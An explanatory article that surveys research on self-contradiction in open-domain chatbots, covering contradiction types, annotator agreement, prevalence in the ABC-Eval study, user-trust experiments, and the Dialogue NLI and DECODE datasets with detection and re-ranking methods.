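# Detecting self-contradiction in open-domain dialogue systems: why it matters and how it has been measured

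## What counts as a contradiction in a conversation

An open-domain dialogue system is a chatbot meant to converse on any topic, rather than perform a fixed task such as booking a table. Occasionally, one of its messages conflicts with something already in the conversation. Researchers call these conflicts contradictions, inconsistencies or consistency errors. They have tried to count them, build software that detects them, and make chatbots that produce fewer of them. This work depends on people agreeing on what a contradiction is, and they agree less often than one might expect.

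### The types

A chatbot contradicts itself when it says something that cannot be true together with something it said earlier in the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it goes rock climbing most Saturdays. She asks how long it has been climbing, and it answers that it has never climbed because heights frighten it. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which chatbots continued the part of a speaker who had hurt a toe doing ballet. When the other speaker asked about ballet practice, one chatbot replied that it did not do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

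If the chatbot's last reply had instead asked how the user's son likes his new school, it would have been a partner contradiction, a statement that conflicts with or misremembers something the user said. Forgetting what the user said can also count. In an example from *CDCONV*, a collection of Chinese conversations (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn. The chatbot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. Asked one message later when chrysanthemums bloom, it says it does not know.

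A reply such as "I climb every weekend, though I have never tried it" contradicts itself within one message, which is called an intra-utterance inconsistency. Sato and colleagues obtained one from the language model Opt-66B, which wrote that it had been to a place and that the place was in a country it had never visited.

The chatbot might also answer that its own two daughters are settling into Leeds nicely. This is role confusion, in which the chatbot treats the user's facts as its own, or its own as the user's. Zheng and colleagues use a narrower test: whether the chatbot's message reads more like the user's answer to the chatbot's previous message than like the chatbot's answer to the user. In their example, the chatbot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks about the user. The user types only a hesitation, and the chatbot then answers its own question, saying that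 it is older and in the third year of senior high.

Finally, suppose the developer has given the chatbot a persona, a short list of facts about the character it plays, that includes a fear of heights. The chatbot's first mention of rock climbing then conflicts with the persona, even though nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

These types can overlap. In another of Sato and colleagues' cases, one speaker says their weekend was snowy and the other says theirs was rainy. The chatbot, continuing for the first speaker, writes that it enjoyed the rain, which is both role confusion and self-contradiction. Zheng and colleagues handled such cases by allowing one label per message, always checking first for conflict within the message, then for role confusion, then for conflict with the history, which includes both the chatbot's and the user's earlier words. In 200 conversations with two Chinese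 chatbots, 54% of the contradictions they found were conflicts with the history, 18% were role confusion and 16% were within a single message. A different checking order would have changed the labels of some cases. How to classify personas is also unsettled. Sato and colleagues treat them as facts outside the conversation and therefore exclude them.

A factual error is different from a self-contradiction. A chatbot that says Ben Nevis is the highest mountain in Europe is wrong, but it can repeat the claim consistently. Similarly, if a chatbot says it goes climbing on Saturdays, the claim is false of the software, but consistency depends on whether the details of the character it presents fit together. A reader can see that two statements conflict without knowing which is true. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a recent paper on factual accuracy, makes finer distinctions, separating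 claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that only lack evidence, from opinions, and from admissions of not knowing. However, its "contradicted" label is wider than the types above because it covers conflict with a reference document as well as with earlier turns.

An announced change of mind is also not a contradiction, because a contradiction requires two statements that the speaker has not withdrawn. If the chatbot had written "I was wrong to say I climb; I don't", the two statements would still be logically incompatible, but it would have withdrawn the first.

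### Natural language inference

Most research on the subject uses the framework of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs for this task, about a hundred times larger than comparable resources of the time. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In the example they were given, a caption about two dogs running through a field entails that there are animals outdoors, is neutral towards the claim that some puppies are chasing a stick, and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch.

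Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied this to chatbots. They assumed that every contradiction is between two sentences, so a new message can be checked by pairing it with each earlier message by the same speaker, or with each line of the persona, and using an NLI model to label each pair. The approach was attractive because labelled pairs and trained models already existed. At first it worked poorly. A model trained on photo captions labelled 47% of their dialogue-derived test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 35%. The same kind of model reached 90% after training on pairs from their own collection, such as one sentence saying the speaker has three sisters and another saying four. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥*, later reduced the three labels to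 two and asked only whether the last message contradicts anything before it.

In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) counted two sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to be true together. They rejected the stricter logical standard, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true, as too narrow to be useful. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true, but most readers who see them together will take them as conflicting reports of one sale. Welleck and colleagues went further and counted any two statements that the same persona would be unlikely to make, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", though a few people are both. The definition of self-contradiction given above uses the word "cannot", which annotators in practice read in this looser, everyday way. Studies that use different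 standards will count different numbers of contradictions in the same conversations.

### Where conversation strains the frame

People talking to each other leave out whatever the other person can fill in. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether the chatbot likes noodles, and it replies that it loves rice. Asked again whether it doesn't like noodles, it replies "I dislike!" Without the questions, the two replies seem to contradict each other about rice, but the dislike is of noodles. A question can also reveal a contradiction, as when the user asks which animals the chatbot likes and it answers "Dogs, cats", then asks which it dislikes and it says it dislikes cats. Without its question, the first reply is only a list of animals. Pronouns cause similar trouble. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own pairwise method, a pronoun in one speaker's message may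 refer to something that only the other speaker has named. Pairing a new message with old ones also misses any contradiction within the new message itself.

Other conflicts depend on common-sense assumptions. Suppose a chatbot writes that its brother is a baker in York, and later that its brother is a pilot based in Singapore. It has contradicted itself only if it has one brother. Bowman and colleagues discussed a similar pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they refer to the same boat. They showed that no blanket rule solves the problem. If annotators never assume that two sentences concern the same event, almost no sentences contradict each other, but if they always assume it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues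 therefore tied both sentences to one photograph. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a successor collection that drops the photographs and includes more abstract writing, such as government documents. Annotators still applied the labels consistently, which surprised the researchers.

Chatbot messages seem to be harder to judge. Sato and colleagues report a chatbot playing someone who has had a promising interview that day. Asked how it went, the chatbot replies that it thinks it did well because "they called me back to set up an interview." The reply makes sense if this means a second interview, but not if it means the one that has just taken place. For such cases, de Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching phrases refer to the same thing unless something clearly suggests otherwise. Most readers probably do the same, but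 the rule leaves room for honest disagreement. Some contradictions also take arithmetic to spot. One chatbot in *CDCONV* says that it works two or three hours a day, then gives its hours as 8.30 in the morning to 6.30 in the evening.

Whether two statements contradict each other can also depend on when they were made. "I haven't had lunch" and "I've had lunch" conflict if they are said ten seconds apart but not if they are said an hour apart, and a pair of sentences without timestamps doesn't show which is the case. In the contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from news and reference texts, one main source was information that had changed as an event unfolded, such as a rising death toll. Similarly, a user who is looking for work in March and complains about her boss in June has not contradicted herself. A chatbot that still asks about the job search in June may have missed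 an update even if it understood every sentence correctly.

### Measuring agreement and detection

Because the judgement is partly a matter of interpretation, studies usually have several people label the same messages and report annotator agreement, corrected for chance. The correction matters most when contradictions are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 100 messages as contradictions, but only 5 of their choices match. They agree on 90 messages, but they would agree on about 82 if each had marked 10 at random. The corrected score divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Fleiss' kappa extends this idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles missing labels.

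Bowman and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 for the contradiction label on photo captions. Sato and colleagues' annotators, who judged chatbot replies, averaged between 0.41 and 0.47. Lewis and colleagues split each message into single claims before labelling and obtained an alpha of 0.83. The tasks and labels differ too much to rank these scores, but the interview example suggests that agreement on chatbot replies would be low.

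A contradiction detector is a model that takes a message and its context and outputs whether the message contradicts the context. If 40 of 1,000 chatbot messages from ordinary use are contradictions, the base rate (the share of messages in ordinary use that are contradictions) is 4%. If a detector flags 100 of these messages and 30 of those are contradictions, its precision (the share of flagged messages that are contradictions) is 30%. Its recall (the share of contradictions that it flags) is 30 out of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 + 0.75), or 43%.

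Precision depends heavily on the base rate of contradictions. On a test set of 500 contradictions and 500 sound messages, the same detector, with the same error rates, would flag about 375 of the first and 36 of the second, raising its precision to 91%. Nie and colleagues ran their best detector on real conversations with 381 contradictions in 8,933 messages. It had a recall of 74% and a precision of 24%, so roughly three of every four alarms were false. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about 96% of the time, so plain accuracy is not very informative. The 381 contradictions don't reflect a natural base rate either, because the researchers had told some of the people chatting to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves.

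### Why consistency should matter

The usual theoretical argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quality includes the rule "Do not say what you believe to be false", and Grice thought this maxim might be more basic than the others, since they apply only if it holds. A listener who hears two incompatible statements can tell that at least one is unreliable, but not which. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of common ground explains why this is a problem even when the topic is trivial. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines it as the information that speakers share and recognise that they share, which changes with each thing they say. The psychologist Herbert Clark added that people work to establish common ground, checking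 as they talk that the other has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. A self-contradiction forces the user to go back and decide which information to discard. A partner contradiction may be worse, because it suggests that the system never shared something the user thought they had both accepted.

The discussion so far concerns conversations between people, and a user could in principle treat a chatbot's messages as mere output and expect nothing of them. But in experiments reviewed by Nass and Moon (2000) in *Machines and Mindlessness*, people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers without thinking about it. Nass, Moon and a third colleague had also found that people apply norms of politeness to computers. Nie and colleagues rely on this research when they argue that users bring human expectations to chatbots and so find self-contradictions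 jarring. This is plausible, but applying stereotypes and politeness norms to a computer is different from expecting it to be consistent, and the computers in those experiments were far simpler than today's chatbots. Clark has proposed instead that people knowingly pretend the machine is an unusual kind of conversational partner. Such users might forgive a contradiction more easily, or might find that it spoils the pretence, and finding out which requires measuring how they react.

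## How often it happens in ordinary conversation, and what it costs

How much contradictions matter depends partly on how often users encounter them. To measure this, researchers need conversations in which nobody is trying to make the chatbot contradict itself, and people to check every message it sends.

The main study of ordinary conversation is *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), which introduced a method called ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). The chatbots it tested date from around 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so its rates are out of date. The study is still useful for its method and its evidence on how often two trained readers find the same contradictions.

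### How the study worked

The researchers tried six chatbots with ten students and dropped two that could not hold a satisfying conversation. The four they kept were BlenderBot 2, an open-source chatbot with a long-term memory; BART-FiD-RAG, which looks up documents before it replies; Emora, which had the highest final score of any entrant in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition; and Blender-Decode, the original BlenderBot with a contradiction detector attached. Blender-Decode writes several candidate replies and sends the one the detector scores as least contradictory, a method called re-ranking.

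Forty-six undergraduates then chatted with the bots about whatever they liked, for at least 30 turns per conversation. A turn is one message from either side, so the chatbot wrote about 15. Each bot took part in 100 conversations, making 400 in all. The students received a $5 gift card for every six conversations. Finch and colleagues describe them as cooperative. After each conversation, the student rated it from 1 to 5 on overall quality and seven other measures, including consistency. After each pair, the student also chose the better conversation.

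Other people then read the conversations and marked whether each chatbot message showed each of 16 behaviours. Self-contradiction and partner contradiction, defined as above, were separate labels. Other labels included repeating earlier information, ignoring the user, getting facts wrong and lacking empathy.

Many of these labels came from earlier lists of chatbot errors. Finch and colleagues relied most on a 2021 taxonomy that Ryuichiro Higashinaka and colleagues built by analysing chatbots' errors. In the same year, Abigail See and Christopher Manning listed the errors of a single deployed chatbot and estimated how much each one affected the overall quality of a conversation. These lists gave researchers a shared vocabulary, but See and Manning did not check whether their results held for other chatbots, and Higashinaka and colleagues did not test whether their labels could be used to distinguish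 between chatbots.

Getting annotators to agree took several attempts. In the first pilot, they had to watch for four to nine behaviours in each task, and Krippendorff's alpha across all the labels was only 0.18. The annotators said there was too much to keep in mind. Finch and colleagues then split the work into smaller tasks of one to four labels, and one task covered repetition and both kinds of contradiction. Agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although they were also reading different conversations.

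The researchers also wrote three training conversations for each task, full of cases that the pilot annotators had got wrong. After labelling each conversation, an annotator saw which labels were wrong and why. Anyone who mislabelled three or more turns of the last conversation could not go on to label contradictions. This screening may have had little effect. In a pilot with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed.

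Few students volunteered to label conversations for the study, and few workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk passed the training, so experienced annotators from the company SurgeHQ did the work. One annotator labelled each conversation, and a second relabelled about a hundred of them.

### How often the chatbots contradicted themselves

Self-contradictions and partner contradictions each appeared in about 5% of the chatbots' messages. *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (Finch, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same data, puts the combined rate at about 10%. BlenderBot 2 contradicted itself in a pilot conversation after the user mentioned a gathering with friends from church. It replied that it hadn't been to church in a long time, then said in its next message that it didn't think it had ever been to a church service.

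A 5% rate per message adds up over a conversation. If each of the chatbot's 15 messages has a 5% chance of contradicting something it said earlier, the average conversation contains 0.75 self-contradictions, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If we count both kinds of contradiction, at a combined rate of 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90¹⁵, or 79%.

These calculations assume that every message is equally likely to contain a contradiction, regardless of what came before it. But a chatbot's first message has nothing to contradict. A chatbot that has lost track of the conversation may also contradict itself several times in a row, in which case more conversations would contain no contradictions than calculated.

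The chatbots defied common sense more often than they contradicted themselves, in about 15–20% of their messages. About 10% of messages ignored what the user had just said. The categories can overlap. If a chatbot claims both that it has been to church and that it has never been, it contradicts itself and also defies common sense. Finch makes the same point about contradictions in general.

The bots also differed widely around the 5% average. Finch and colleagues compared them in pairs, using 32 conversations per bot, and found that self-contradiction rates differed at the 1% significance level in five of the six pairs. Each bot wrote about 480 messages, so rates near 5% have to be three or four percentage points apart to reach that level. Some bots therefore probably contradicted themselves several times as often as others. Rates of partner contradiction did not differ at that level, but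 Finch and colleagues warn that this similarity may be a coincidence of the four bots they chose.

The study found consistency errors to be prevalent in all four bots, including Blender-Decode, so re-ranking did not solve the problem. It may still have helped, but the study did not test the same BlenderBot without the detector, which is the comparison needed to find out. BlenderBot 2 cannot fill that role because it is a different model with its own memory.

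### How far the annotators agreed

The rate also depends on who labels the conversations. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, tested whether ChatGPT could do the annotators' job, using the 108 conversations (1,634 chatbot messages) that had two sets of labels. For comparison, they also scored the human annotators against each other.

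The two annotators disagreed about self-contradiction in 6.9% of the messages, or about 113. Treating one annotator's labels as correct and the other's as predictions gave an F1 of 44.3%. These figures imply that both annotators marked the same messages as self-contradictory in about 45 cases, since 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 113) is about 44%. The same arithmetic works for other labels, and the last three columns of this table come from such calculations.

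| Label | Messages marked, average of two annotators | Both annotators marked | At least one marked | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 101 (6.2%) | 45 (2.7%) | 158 (9.7%) | 0.41 |
| Partner contradiction | 151 (9.2%) | 74 (4.5%) | 229 (14.0%) | 0.44 |
| Repetition | 129 (7.9%) | 75 (4.6%) | 182 (11.1%) | 0.55 |
| Factual error | 122 (7.5%) | 83 (5.1%) | 161 (9.9%) | 0.65 |

The partner contradiction rate here is well above 5%, so the headline figure is best treated as rough. More worryingly, when one annotator marked a self-contradiction, the other marked the same message less than half the time. Agreement on self-contradiction (an alpha of 0.41) was the lowest for any of the nine behaviours that Finch, Paek and Choi examined, and about the same as Sato and colleagues' annotators achieved. A conversation with 15 chatbot messages has about a 34% chance of containing a self-contradiction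 if only the messages that both annotators marked count, and a 78% chance if every message that either annotator marked counts.

The higher figure is closer to the truth if most disagreements between annotators were oversights. Spotting a contradiction means remembering everything the chatbot has said over 30 turns, and a tired reader could easily miss one. But some cases are debatable. In one conversation, the chatbot said it had not heard of the singer Doja Cat and asked whether she had any albums. The user recommended *Planet Her*, and the chatbot replied that the album was amazing and had a distinct sound. These statements conflict only indirectly, because someone who has never heard of a singer presumably doesn't already know her album. Human annotators counted this as a self-contradiction, but ChatGPT did not.

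### Ratings from 1 to 5

Many researchers ask people to rate the consistency of a whole conversation from 1 to 5 instead of labelling individual messages, which is much quicker. ABC-Eval's annotators took a median of 2.8 minutes to rate a conversation on all eight scales, compared with 15.2 minutes for the set of yes/no labels that Finch and colleagues recommended. But a rating of 3 doesn't show how many contradictions there were or where they occurred. It also mixes the two types of contradiction, because annotators had to judge whether the chatbot's replies contradicted any other information in the dialogue.

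With the same number of conversations per bot, and a looser 5% threshold for significance, the consistency ratings distinguished two of the six pairs of chatbots, while the yes/no label for self-contradiction distinguished five. This may be partly because the bots had similar rates of partner contradiction, which would make their overall consistency ratings more similar.

Yes/no labels have a smaller advantage in annotator agreement. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, report an alpha of 0.36 between SurgeHQ annotators who rated the same conversations for consistency. The yes/no labels for self-contradiction reach 0.41 by the calculation above. Finch and colleagues concluded that most of their yes/no labels were more reliable than ratings. This is true of factual errors and repetition, but the gain is smaller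 for contradiction. Expertise may improve agreement more than the label format does. Three chatbot developers who rated some of the same conversations reached 0.48, though only 25 conversations had two ratings from that group.

People who took part in a conversation also judged its consistency differently from people who only read it. Alpha between the students who had chatted and the SurgeHQ annotators was 0.20 for consistency ratings, and 0.01, barely above chance, when both groups chose the more consistent of two conversations. Finch, Finch and Choi suggest that outsiders are better judges of consistency because they are less emotionally attached to the conversation. That may be right for counting contradictions, but outsiders' judgments are less suited to measuring how much contradictions harm a conversation, because users may not have noticed the contradictions that outsiders find.

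### Contradictions and users' opinions

Finch and colleagues tested whether contradictions made conversations worse by measuring how well the share of a chatbot's messages with a given label predicted the student's rating of the conversation's overall quality. Annotators, not the students, assigned the labels. If the same person had labeled and rated a conversation, disliking it might have led them both to rate it lower and to find more errors in it.

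They used R², the proportion of the variation in ratings that the label accounts for. An R² of 1 means the label predicts every rating exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them at all. Both kinds of contradiction were among the labels with a substantial relationship to quality, along with repetition, irrelevance, errors of common sense and a lack of empathy. Finch later singled out partner contradictions as one of the two strongest predictors.

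The effect is "substantial" only in relative terms, however. In Finch's account of the results, no single label has an R² much above 0.10. If students' ratings typically fall about 1 point from the average, predicting them from a label with an R² of 0.10 would reduce the typical error to about 0.95 points. Even all 16 labels together explained not much more than a quarter of the variation. Some of this weakness must come from the labels. If two annotators often mark different messages, neither annotator's labels accurately measure how contradictory a conversation was, and the measured relationship will be weaker than the real one.

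Finch and colleagues also tested whether each label added information that the others lacked. They started with all the labels and removed them one at a time, each time choosing the label whose removal hurt the prediction least. Self-contradiction was one of the labels that did add information. They do not highlight partner contradiction as another, even though it predicted well by itself. Perhaps a chatbot that forgets what the user said also tends to ignore the user or respond without empathy, so other labels already apply to the same conversations.

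None of this establishes that contradictions caused the lower ratings. The 400 conversations came from only four chatbots, which differed in many ways. Suppose one chatbot contradicts itself in 2% of its messages and writes lively replies, while another contradicts itself in 8% and writes dull ones. Students will prefer the first, and contradictions will correlate with lower ratings even if nobody noticed them. Another thousand conversations with the same two chatbots would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but would be no better evidence that contradictions lowered the ratings.

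Adding the other labels to the regression deals with this only if they capture everything else that differs between the bots, and there is no label for dullness. Comparing conversations with the same bot would be better but still not conclusive because, for example, a user who often changes the subject might both cause more contradictions and enjoy the conversation less.

### Experiments on inconsistency and trust

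An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly choosing who sees an inconsistency. The most direct experiment would take a conversation, change one message so that it contradicts an earlier one, and compare how people react to the two versions. The three studies described here each use a design close to this.

The closest study is *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 252 people in the US and the UK to read an AI assistant's answer about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person read one, two or three passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany, so some people read passages that agreed and others read passages that conflicted. The researchers edited the passages to make otherwise matching points in different words. Everyone then answered three questions about the content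 and rated the AI's capability on a seven-point scale.

Conflicting passages lowered readers' ratings of the AI's capability by 0.16 standard deviations, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). This is a small effect, given that the AI gave two different answers to the only question it was asked. Some readers reacted strongly, including one who wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others thought the reasoning in the passages was sound even though the conclusions differed.

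The conflict also made people less likely to adopt the AI's answer. They had guessed the answer before reading anything. Among those whose guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 adopted the AI's answer when the passages agreed or there was only one. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer. Lee and colleagues see this as a benefit, since people who notice a conflict may be less inclined to accept an AI's answers without question.

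The researchers also report that inconsistency improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people who read consistent ones. A gain of 0.13 standard deviations appeared only after they adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. There was no significant gain among people who read three passages. The effect of conflict is hard to separate from the effect of the share correct, because that share is always 0 or 100% when the passages agree and always in between when they conflict. The comprehension score also depended partly on giving the true answer, so someone who perfectly understood two passages about Germany would lose a mark for answering "Germany" if the true answer was another country.

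This study tests how people respond when one system makes incompatible claims, but not in a conversation. Participants saw the passages together on the screen, and the researchers had explained in advance why there would be more than one. A chatbot user gets no such explanation and has to remember the first claim to notice that the second conflicts with it. A contradiction in conversation could therefore be less damaging, because fewer people would notice it, or more damaging to those who do.

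*User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* uses "inconsistency" to mean changes in the style of a chatbot's answers from one problem to the next, which is further from self-contradiction. In the study, 31 graduate students solved verbal reasoning problems with help from a chatbot that a person was secretly operating. Some of its answers were long, unstructured or ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust (correlation of 0.62) and a worse effect on their learning (0.50). Neither trust nor perceived learning was related to how many problems they solved correctly.

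The facts in those answers did not have to conflict, so the study is about variation in style. Its main correlations are also between self-reports from the same students, and a student who disliked the chatbot from the start might have complained about both its inconsistency and its trustworthiness. Still, the study found no link with performance, which suggests that losing trust in a chatbot and getting worse results from it are separate problems.

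Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, used live conversations. They asked 257 people in the UK to complete three banking tasks with a chatbot, such as finding out what to do about an unknown transaction. The chatbot worked throughout for some people and failed on the first, second or third task for others. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the user to rephrase it, and finally said it could not help. The researchers measured trust in the chatbot after each task and again at the end.

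Breakdowns reduced people's trust in the chatbot, and overall trust was lower when the breakdown was more recent. When a later task went well, their trust in the chatbot for that task recovered, and so did their mood. The researchers had expected breakdowns to do more harm when the task was important, but found little difference.

A contradiction could cause a breakdown of this kind. Finch and colleagues note that coherence problems seemed to be a leading cause of breakdowns in earlier research on detecting them. But the chatbot in this experiment never contradicted itself, so the results don't apply directly to contradictions. Its failures were impossible to miss, and it apologised for them. If users recover from a contradiction in the same way, one near the start of a long conversation should do little lasting harm to their trust. However, a user who doesn't notice the contradiction may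 keep relying on the wrong statement, even if the rest of the conversation goes well.

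## Contradictions written on purpose

Collecting contradictions from ordinary conversation is slow. At the roughly 5% rate that Finch and colleagues found, an annotator reads about 20 chatbot messages to find one self-contradiction, and a detector needs thousands of training examples. Early researchers therefore created contradictions deliberately.

Two collections of deliberately constructed contradictions shaped the field. Welleck and colleagues built Dialogue NLI in 2018 by pairing existing sentences according to rules. Nie and colleagues built DECODE (DialoguE COntradiction DEtection) in 2020 by paying people to write contradictions. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) still begins its history of the subject with these two. The chatbots and detectors involved are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence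 of how current systems perform.

### Dialogue NLI

Dialogue NLI was built from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers who each played an assigned persona. Workers reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object. "I have a pet dog", for example, became (i, have_pet, dog). They chose the relation from a fixed list covering topics such as jobs, homes, relatives, possessions and tastes.

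A program then attached a persona sentence's triple to a message by the same speaker if the message contained the triple's object or was worded similarly enough to the persona sentence. If the speaker's persona included a pet dog, "No, but my dog sometimes does" would get the pet dog triple, and so would a complaint about a neighbour's dog.

Once the sentences had triples, rules could label any pair of them. Two sentences with the same triple entailed each other. Welleck and colleagues produced contradictions by three methods:

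- Changing the relation, so that a sentence about liking cooking contradicts one about disliking it.
- Changing the object, so that a sentence about being short contradicts one about being tall.
- Replacing a number in a sentence with a different random number.

Neutral pairs included messages with no triple, such as greetings, and pairs of facts from the same persona, which were presumably compatible.

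Rules take little work because they can pair every sentence in one group with every sentence in another. If 50 sentences express a liking for cooking and 20 express a dislike, they make 1,000 contradictions. The finished collection had 310,110 training pairs, of which 110,110 were contradictions, and 16,500 pairs each for validation and testing.

But the rules also produce false contradictions. About 70% of the training contradictions came from changing the object, which only works if a person can have just one of the thing in question. This is reasonable for a favourite colour, but the list of such relations also included previous professions, so statements from someone who used to teach and used to wait tables would be labelled a contradiction.

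Welleck and colleagues checked the rules by having three workers label each of the 16,500 test pairs, and kept the 12,376 (75%) where at least two workers agreed with the rule's label. Among contradictions, they kept 88% of those made by changing a number but only 67% of those made by changing the object. They did not check the training pairs this way. If those pairs were of similar quality, more than a quarter of the training contradictions would have failed the check.

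Models could apparently also guess some of the labels from the wording of a single sentence. A model given only the second sentence of each pair labelled 52% of the checked pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. A sentence cannot contradict anything by itself, so the model must have learned which kinds of sentence tended to appear in contradictory pairs. The problem was worse in the photo-caption collection, where a model given only one sentence of each pair scored 69%.

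The main limitation of Dialogue NLI is that its triples describe personal facts, so they cannot represent a speaker recommending a film and later calling it unwatchable. Most pairs also compare a message with a persona line, or two persona lines. Welleck and colleagues released pairs of messages as well, but hardly used them in their experiments. A model trained on this data therefore learns mostly about persona contradictions rather than conflicts between two things a chatbot has said.

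Welleck and colleagues used their detector for re-ranking. The chatbot gave each candidate reply a score, and they lowered the score of any candidate that seemed to contradict the persona:

new score = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

The candidate's original score is sᵢ, and s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the candidates in first and k-th place. The term cᵢ is the detector's highest confidence that the candidate contradicts a persona line, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. With the paper's settings (λ = 1 and k = 10), a top candidate with cᵢ = 1 falls to tenth place. In one of the paper's examples, the persona loved country music but the chatbot's top-ranked reply was "yes. I do not like country though". Re-ranking moved it below candidates such as "i really like country".

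In an automatic test about possessions, re-ranking reduced the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 9.0%. The improvement was smaller when people chatted with the system, marking 23% of its messages as contradictory without re-ranking and 19% with it, based on 100 conversations each. After adjusting for how strict each annotator was, these figures were 25% and 16%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The automatic test likely showed a larger improvement partly because its contradictions were made by the same rules as those in the detector's training data.

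### Unlikelihood training

Re-ranking leaves the chatbot unchanged, whereas Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used Dialogue NLI to train it directly. For the entailing and neutral pairs, they used ordinary training, which raises the probability p that the model gives to each word of an example reply by minimising the sum of −log p. For the contradictory pairs, they minimised the sum of −log(1 − p), which penalises the model for giving those words a high probability. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 2.3, compared with about 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.1.

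Before this training, the model gave a higher probability to the contradictory sentence than to a neutral one in 82% of test pairs. Li and colleagues think this is because a contradiction repeats many words from the sentence it contradicts. After training, the model preferred the neutral sentence in 78% of pairs and became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Nie and colleagues point out that the study measured probabilities and did not check whether the chatbot's generated replies contained fewer contradictions. According to *MoCoRP* (2025), later work with NLI data has focused on keeping chatbots consistent with their personas.

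### How people wrote the DECODE contradictions

Nie and colleagues wanted to cover contradictions about any topic. In their task, a detector is given a conversation with messages u₀, u₁, …, uₙ and should output 1 if the last message, uₙ, contradicts an earlier message, and 0 otherwise. Preferably, it should also list the earlier messages that uₙ contradicts.

To get examples, Nie and colleagues gave crowd workers part of an existing conversation between two people. The conversations came from four collections covering encyclopaedic topics, emotional experiences, personas and a mixture of these. Each worker added one or two messages, the last of which contradicted what had come before, and then marked every earlier message involved in the contradiction. Nie and colleagues set no rules about what kind of contradiction to write.

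In one example, a speaker hopes that the other person will stay in touch with some old friends. The other person remarks that friends sometimes grow apart. The first speaker agrees, and advises forgetting about them and moving on. No triple in Dialogue NLI could express this conflict. Whether it is a contradiction is also debatable, because the first speaker could have been persuaded.

Before contributing, each worker had to judge five conversations correctly, three of which ended in a contradiction. Each worker could write at most 20 examples, so that the habits of a few prolific writers would not dominate the data. The 17,713 contradictions therefore came from at least 886 people.

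Three other workers then checked about 6,300 of the contradictions. All three saw a contradiction in 65% of cases, and two of the three did in another 19%. In the remaining 16%, at most one did. This is a lot of disagreement, given that every writer had been trying to produce a contradiction.

Nie and colleagues used only the 4,121 unanimous cases for development and testing. The training examples did not have to pass the check. Leaving out contradictions that people disagree about makes the test labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than real use.

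A detector also needs conversations without contradictions. Nie and colleagues took these from the same four collections, in equal numbers and with a similar range of lengths. They also made two additional test sets by editing the test contradictions, and collected a separate set of conversations with chatbots. The released data has six parts:

| Part | Conversations | Ending in a contradiction |
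|---|---|---|
| Training | 27,184 | half |
| Development | 4,026 | half |
| Main test | 4,216 | half |
| Human–bot test | 764 | half |
| Two messages added | 2,079 | all |
| Contradicted messages removed | 2,011 | none |

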